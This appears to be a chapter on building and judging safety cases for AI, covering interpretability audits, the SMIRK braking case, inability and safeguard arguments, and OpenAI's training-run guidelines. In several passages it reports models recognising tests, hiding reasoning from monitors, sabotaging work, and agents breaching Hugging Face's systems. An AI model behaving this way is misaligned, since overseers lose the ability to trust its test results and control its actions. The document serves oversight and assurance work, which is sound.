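| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and even that difference could be due to chance. A safety case therefore cannot assume that users will catch errors because the product displays explanations. The developer has to show that users catch them by testing with wrong outputs, since a trial in which the AI is nearly always right mainly measures how much it helps.

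### What EASA asks for, and for whom

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the information.

| Person | When | What the applicant provides | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer or certifier | During development and approval, and when behaviour changes | Ways to see what the network responds to and what influenced an output | Finding bias, weak areas and unintended behaviour |
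| Pilot | During the flight | A relevant reason in time to act, with the system's confidence where needed | Judging advice and anticipating what the system will do |
| Investigator | After an accident or incident | A recording of inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew | Reconstructing what happened |

The needs in the engineer's row are the hardest to meet. EASA accepts that its learning assurance process may not make a complex network transparent enough, and the methods it suggests for engineers are examples for networks that process images. Explanations for pilots should not always increase trust, because a pilot who is warned of a malfunction should rely on the system less.

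The investigator's row requires no insight into the weights. Recording has to start no later than the system does, and in an airborne system the memory that holds the recording must survive a crash. Developers of frontier models could adopt this requirement now by recording each instruction, tool command and reply, along with the model version. Such a record shows what an agent did but not why it did it.

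### Why developers look inside frontier models

A frontier model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as the model writes down what matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now prioritises detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of incidents.

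The simplest tool is a probe, which looks for one stated concept in a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes text. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect texts with and without deception, record the activations for each, and train a set of weights w so that the score

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

is high for deceptive texts and low for the others. Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations. A probe can find only a concept that somebody thought of and could illustrate with examples. A sparse autoencoder avoids the first limitation by learning to split activations into a long list of features, which researchers label afterwards. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the features that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

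Researchers can also trace a circuit, the chain of internal steps that leads to an answer. They work out which parts feed which others, then switch some off and see whether the answer changes. This test matters for a safety case because a probe may respond to a signal that accompanies a behaviour without causing it.

Developers combine such tools in audits before release. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes one that translates activations into sentences. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed that the model recognised tests without saying so. In earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* names as an influence, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being in a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. A developer can use this method to check whether a clean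 test result depended on the model recognising the test. Suppressing a signal may also disturb the model in other ways, so the developer should compare the effect with that of suppressing random signals.

### The dispute over readable neurons

Interpretability researchers moved to tools such as sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the researchers had misread the evidence. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

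Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new figures preliminary and the argument a working hypothesis. The figures depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations are counted and on what is considered a single job.

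Later work supports part of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that relatively few neurons matter at each step and that short descriptions can predict when they activate. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent judged only by the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

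A model would still be hard to follow even if its neurons were readable. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so an engineer usually cannot point to one neuron as the place where a fact is stored. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so anyone following a prediction would have far more to read in the largest model.

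*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to does not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. To predict behaviour from the internals, a safety case needs to explain how the neurons work together, and nobody can do that for a frontier model.

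### Whether incomplete evidence can strengthen a case

The main objection to using these tools in a safety case is that they cannot show that a harmful tendency is absent. ZURB's *You can see inside the model now* quotes Tom McGrath, one of the researchers behind the Goodfire paper, as saying that something may be there even if it does not show up, and that an audit needs more of a guarantee. The tools can also suggest structure that means little. Sparse autoencoders produce features even for a network with random weights, which has learnt nothing, and common quality measures often fail to distinguish these from features of a trained network.

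Incomplete evidence can still be useful if it fails in different circumstances from the rest. Suppose a developer initially gives a 10% probability that its model has a hidden harmful aim. Of the models with such an aim, 80% would pass the behavioural tests because they recognise them. All sound models would pass. After a clean result the probability is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

so the tests have barely helped. Now add an internal audit that detects half of the harmful models and wrongly flags one sound model in 100. A clean audit lowers the probability to about 4.3%, while an alarm raises it to about 82%. The audit is therefore much better at overturning a safety case than at supporting one. A clean audit also adds almost nothing if the audit misses the same models as the tests, as happens when a common cause defeats a component and its monitor.

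Anthropic already uses evidence about models' internals, though cautiously. In a risk report, it lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" alongside tests of sabotage ability and exercises with deliberately flawed models.

### What a finding needs before it counts

The calculation above assumed that the audit misses half of the harmful models. A safety case needs a measured miss rate, which developers can estimate by building models with known hidden behaviours and asking auditors who haven't been told what the behaviours are to find them. If the auditors miss 6 of 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 51%, at 95% confidence. Even if they find all 20, it could be as high as 14%. These figures apply to real hidden behaviours only if the constructed ones are equally hard to find. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that audits caught models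 that sabotaged work overtly, but that automated auditors missed subtle sabotage unless people also read the transcripts.

A finding must also hold for the model that people will use. Anthropic trained its autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview on one middle layer of a snapshot from late in training. To use the results in a safety case, Anthropic would have to show that the released version represents the same concepts in the same way. It would also learn little about signals that appear only in other layers. Much of the evidence about neurons comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of it to carry over to models with unpublished designs, but notes that nobody outside the companies that build those models knows whether the techniques work on them. The developer should measure a probe's miss rate again after any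 retraining, including later adjustments by customers.

Finally, the finding has to bear on a claim about a hazard. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which is also on the Mythos Preview list, supports no such claim until somebody shows how it affects what the model does. Research on unlearning, which is training intended to remove dangerous knowledge, bears on such claims much more directly. A developer might claim that its model cannot help with cyberattacks because it no longer knows the relevant facts, and support this with low scores on a cybersecurity test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone such training and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the developer's method only hid the knowledge, the low scores would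 be accurate but the claim would be false, and the safety case would have to show that attackers cannot bring the knowledge back.

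## Assembling the whole case and judging it

A reviewer has to decide whether the pieces of evidence in a safety case add up to its main claim. This is hard to practise because companies seldom publish a whole case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a neural network, along with its code and data. SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. RISE, a Swedish research institute, built it with several engineering companies. They followed AMLAS, the University of York's method, which calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items.

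### SMIRK from the main claim to the evidence

When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

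The main claim is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Each half of the claim addresses one hazard. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, called "ghost braking", which could be fatal too and which the driver has almost no chance to counteract.

| Part of the case | What SMIRK's case contains |
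|---|---|
| Operating domain | A single-lane country road on a clear day, up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line |
| Requirements on the network | Limits on missed pedestrians, false detections, errors in position and running time |
| Data | 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures, and 100 with five plain shapes, such as cones |
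| Test of the network | 208,884 images of figures and shapes absent from the training data, run by engineers who had not developed the network |
| Test of the whole system | 25 scenes with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, each repeated with small random changes |

The network learned from three figures. The final test used three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker. The test produced these results.

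| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone fails the third requirement. The autoencoder brings false detections within the limit, so the claim about ghost braking depends on it. But the autoencoder also rejects real people, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

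Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but their figures cast doubt on this. The requirement for runs of five images, as first written, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of runs. The test used a limit of 3%. The complete system had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test but would have failed the original requirement.

The other reason is the road worker, who accounts for about 2,600 of the 2,927 misses. Each figure appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The autoencoder was trained on adults in casual and business clothes and probably treated the worker's clothing as unfamiliar. The team did not analyse the worker separately, as it did children, whom it considered the most difficult group. SMIRK missed only 0.8% of children at that range.

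In the test of the whole system, SMIRK braked in every scene with a pedestrian and in none with a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 main pedestrian scenes. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away, and the car could not stop in time. SMIRK braked for the road worker in all eight scenes that included him, counting the repeats. But a system that failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters would have a 47% chance of braking in all eight.

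In the simulator, cones and pyramids stand in for everything on a road that is not a person, so the tests provide no evidence of how SMIRK would respond to deer or road signs. Borg and colleagues list this as one of their main lessons and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The 93% requirement came from a worked example in AMLAS, not from a tolerable rate of collisions. Readers can check whether SMIRK meets its requirements, but they can't determine whether a car that met them would be safe enough.

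### Arguing that the model cannot do the harm

The simplest safety case for a frontier model is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause a particular harm even if someone wanted it to. UK AISI's 2024 template applies this to cyberattacks. The developer first describes how someone could do serious damage with the model's help. It then chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need the same skills, and sets the tools and number of attempts the model will have. If the model fails these tasks, the developer concludes that the model could not help enough with the real attack to pose an unacceptable risk.

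The argument depends mainly on the claim that failing the exercises implies failing at the attack. Feakins and colleagues point out that the template supports its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. It includes no argument for why the evidence is enough.

Suppose an attack has five stages and the model completes each half the time. It then completes the whole attack in only 3% of attempts, but a user who can try 50 times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. If an expert handles two of the stages, the chance per attempt rises to 12.5%. The safety case therefore has to specify how many attempts and how much human help it allows for.

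One successful attack would defeat the argument, as would a sign that the model had failed on purpose or a new tool that raised its scores. Developers should expect the argument to fail, as it has for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The policy is voluntary. An inability case should include a plan of this kind from the start, because the developer will need another argument immediately once the first one fails.

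### Arguing that safeguards stop misuse

The usual replacement is an argument that the model could help with the harm but that safeguards will stop nearly everyone who tries. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a developer might make this argument. Hired attackers measure how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards. The developer uses the result to model how many real attackers would give up and to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent. It repeats the estimate after release as new attacks appear.

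Suppose that, without safeguards, a model would lead to ten additional successful attacks a year, and that the safeguards make 90% of the attackers give up, leaving one additional attack. Now suppose that somebody publishes a method that defeats the safeguards, and that attempts are spread evenly over the year. The expected number of additional attacks that year rises to about 1.3 if the developer takes two weeks to block the method, and to 5.5 if it takes six months. The case therefore depends as much on how quickly the developer repairs the safeguards as on how strong they were originally.

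The case depends most on the claim that real attackers will find the safeguards at least as hard to defeat as the hired attackers did. That claim would fail if someone found an easy method that works on any request, or stole the model's weights. A published method may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the calculation above does not include them.

### What developers' risk reports argue

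Developers also publish risk reports, which assess the risk from a particular model in use. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic did not consider these two claims sufficient alone, so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

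A reviewer should ask whether both claims could be false for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A model skilled enough to sabotage work undetected might also be skilled enough to hide its goals in tests. If so, much of the support for the first claim depends on the second, and evidence that the model had become better at concealment would weaken both.

Outsiders have begun to check such reports. METR reviewed Anthropic's. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence about a training error in which a model's written reasoning affected its grades. Such an error could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and monitors would then miss them. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. These reviews are valuable because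 the reviewers did not write the case, but a company still decides whom to invite and what to show them.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

A model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

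On 28 September 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a case that covers the training itself, the containment of the model and the monitoring of the run.
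2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can stop the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

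The case has to include specific evidence on training, containment and monitoring. For training, the team checks its data and graders, repairs exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For containment, the team hardens the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, has people attack it continuously, and keeps tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. For monitoring, the team has to show that the system catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour.

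The guidelines also try to change incentives. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to verify the case. After a serious incident, the company has to publish its findings.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity. A training case depends mainly on the claim that the sandbox and the monitors will hold against a model that is still gaining ability. An untested escape route or a new kind of misbehaviour that the monitors do not recognise would defeat that claim.

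The guidelines, as 卜 describes them, specify steps and people but don't set a tolerable level of risk, so two reviewers could apply very different standards to the same run. Everyone who can veto the run works for the company that wants it to continue, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy an outside authority.

The dissent report's success will depend on whether employees feel free to dissent. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation published in The Straits Times, covers events before the guidelines. Two employees had warned executives that the company was not protecting its systems well enough. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

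Korbak, Wang and Balesni make a related complaint in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety staff, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They say the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is one side of a dispute. But a dissent report would be worth little if its author feared dismissal, however good the procedure looked on paper. The pauses in August are evidence on the other side, since they show that the company will sometimes stop training even when doing so sets it back.

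### Whether frontier cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues object that most published work on frontier safety cases deals with a finished model. The developer tests it, finds nothing unacceptable and argues that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. Engineers fire birds at engines before approving them, but that test is one step among many.

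Their own sample case is organised differently. For each hazard, it describes what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards. To limit help with weapons, for example, a developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, then train the model to refuse, then add filters. Before building starts, managers might also reject a design whose reasoning nobody could read. Testing the finished model can reveal the effects of a bad decision at these stages, but usually too late to reverse it easily.

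Part of this criticism is now out of date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the works the criticism discusses, already asked developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted design and training as development. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

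The FAA objects to the European aviation process on the grounds that good development records cannot replace tests of the finished component. This objection is harder to answer, but the records matter most where the tests are weakest. If a training error has rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, the model may show no problems in any test that relies on that reasoning, and a reviewer could learn only from the training record not to trust the result.

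Feakins and colleagues also argue that more capable models need safer organisations. They disagree with earlier work by Hilton and colleagues, which they read as treating an organisation's culture as relevant only for models of low capability. David Robinson would probably agree with Feakins and colleagues. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, then resigned and blamed the company's culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

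### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

The oldest objection to safety cases applies whether or not the system contains a neural network. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, because they notice results that fit and explain away those that don't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm instead.

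The standard example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and they therefore criticise a frontier AI paper that recommends reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. But a risk case can still be a useful supplement even if it was rejected as a replacement, and OpenAI's dissent report is a small version of such a supplement.

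Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires engineers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. Engineers record each defeater in the safety case and investigate it. If it is wrong, they explain why; otherwise, they change the system or the argument, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt that somebody has to accept. They may stop only when they can justify believing that no credible new information would change the decision.

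In SMIRK's case, "the autoencoder rejects people in unfamiliar clothing" would be a defeater, and the results for the road worker support it. The team could add road workers to the training data, but it would then need another unfamiliar figure for the final test. It could also limit the domain to roads without roadworks, but that would exclude some of the people most likely to be standing in the road.

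Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose 99% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones pass a test. A reviewer who began with even odds should be only 52% confident that a model is safe after it passes. If 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass a different test, the same reviewer should be 75% confident after a pass. The second test is better evidence, but a team that wants its case to succeed has an obvious reason to choose the first, because its model is more likely to pass that test whether or not it is safe.

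Confidence also falls as the number of claims grows. If a case needs n claims, and a reviewer has a doubt d about each, the probability that at least one is false is at most

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

A safety case that depends on all ten of its claims, each deserving 95% confidence, could leave a doubt of up to 50%. If the claims were independent, the doubt would be about 40%. A long case can be weak even when every step looks reasonable, so a reviewer should spend the most time on the few claims with the largest doubts.

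Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objects to safety cases for frontier models on similar grounds. Feakins and colleagues report his argument that writing a case makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing a badly made one.

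That reply is right about what safety engineers intend, but the Nimrod case shows that the bad kind of safety case also occurs in industries with long experience. The incentives are worse for a frontier developer, which often writes its own case, chooses the reviewers and loses money with each month of delay. A list of defeaters can help only if some of them led to a change, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the first version had no flaws or nobody looked hard for them.

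### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with limited time can start with these questions. They apply to both braking systems and frontier models. A bad answer to any of them is a reason to withhold approval until the team has a better one.

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the case claim, and for which version, users, tools and setting? | The claim is about "the model", and the tests used a different version or different tools |
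| Where do the limits come from? | The team borrowed them from another product or loosened them after seeing results |
| How did the team look for hazards? | The list contains only the hazards for which the team already had tests |
| Which claim carries the most weight, and what result would defeat it? | Nobody can name a result that would stop the release |
| Would an unsafe system have failed these tests? | The team has never run them on a system known to be unsafe |
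| What do the averages hide? | The case gives one overall rate, or breaks it down only for groups that did well |
| How do the test conditions differ from real use, including deliberate attacks? | The case calls the tests "representative" and gives no data on use or on the attackers' skill |
| Which safeguards could fail together? | The case multiplies failure rates that nobody has measured jointly |
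| What went wrong during development? | The record begins with the finished system or contains no failures |
| Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what changed as a result? | The critics saw only a summary, or their report changed nothing |
| Who accepts the remaining risk, and what would make them withdraw the system? | The case names a committee but no person, and gives no value at which anyone must act |
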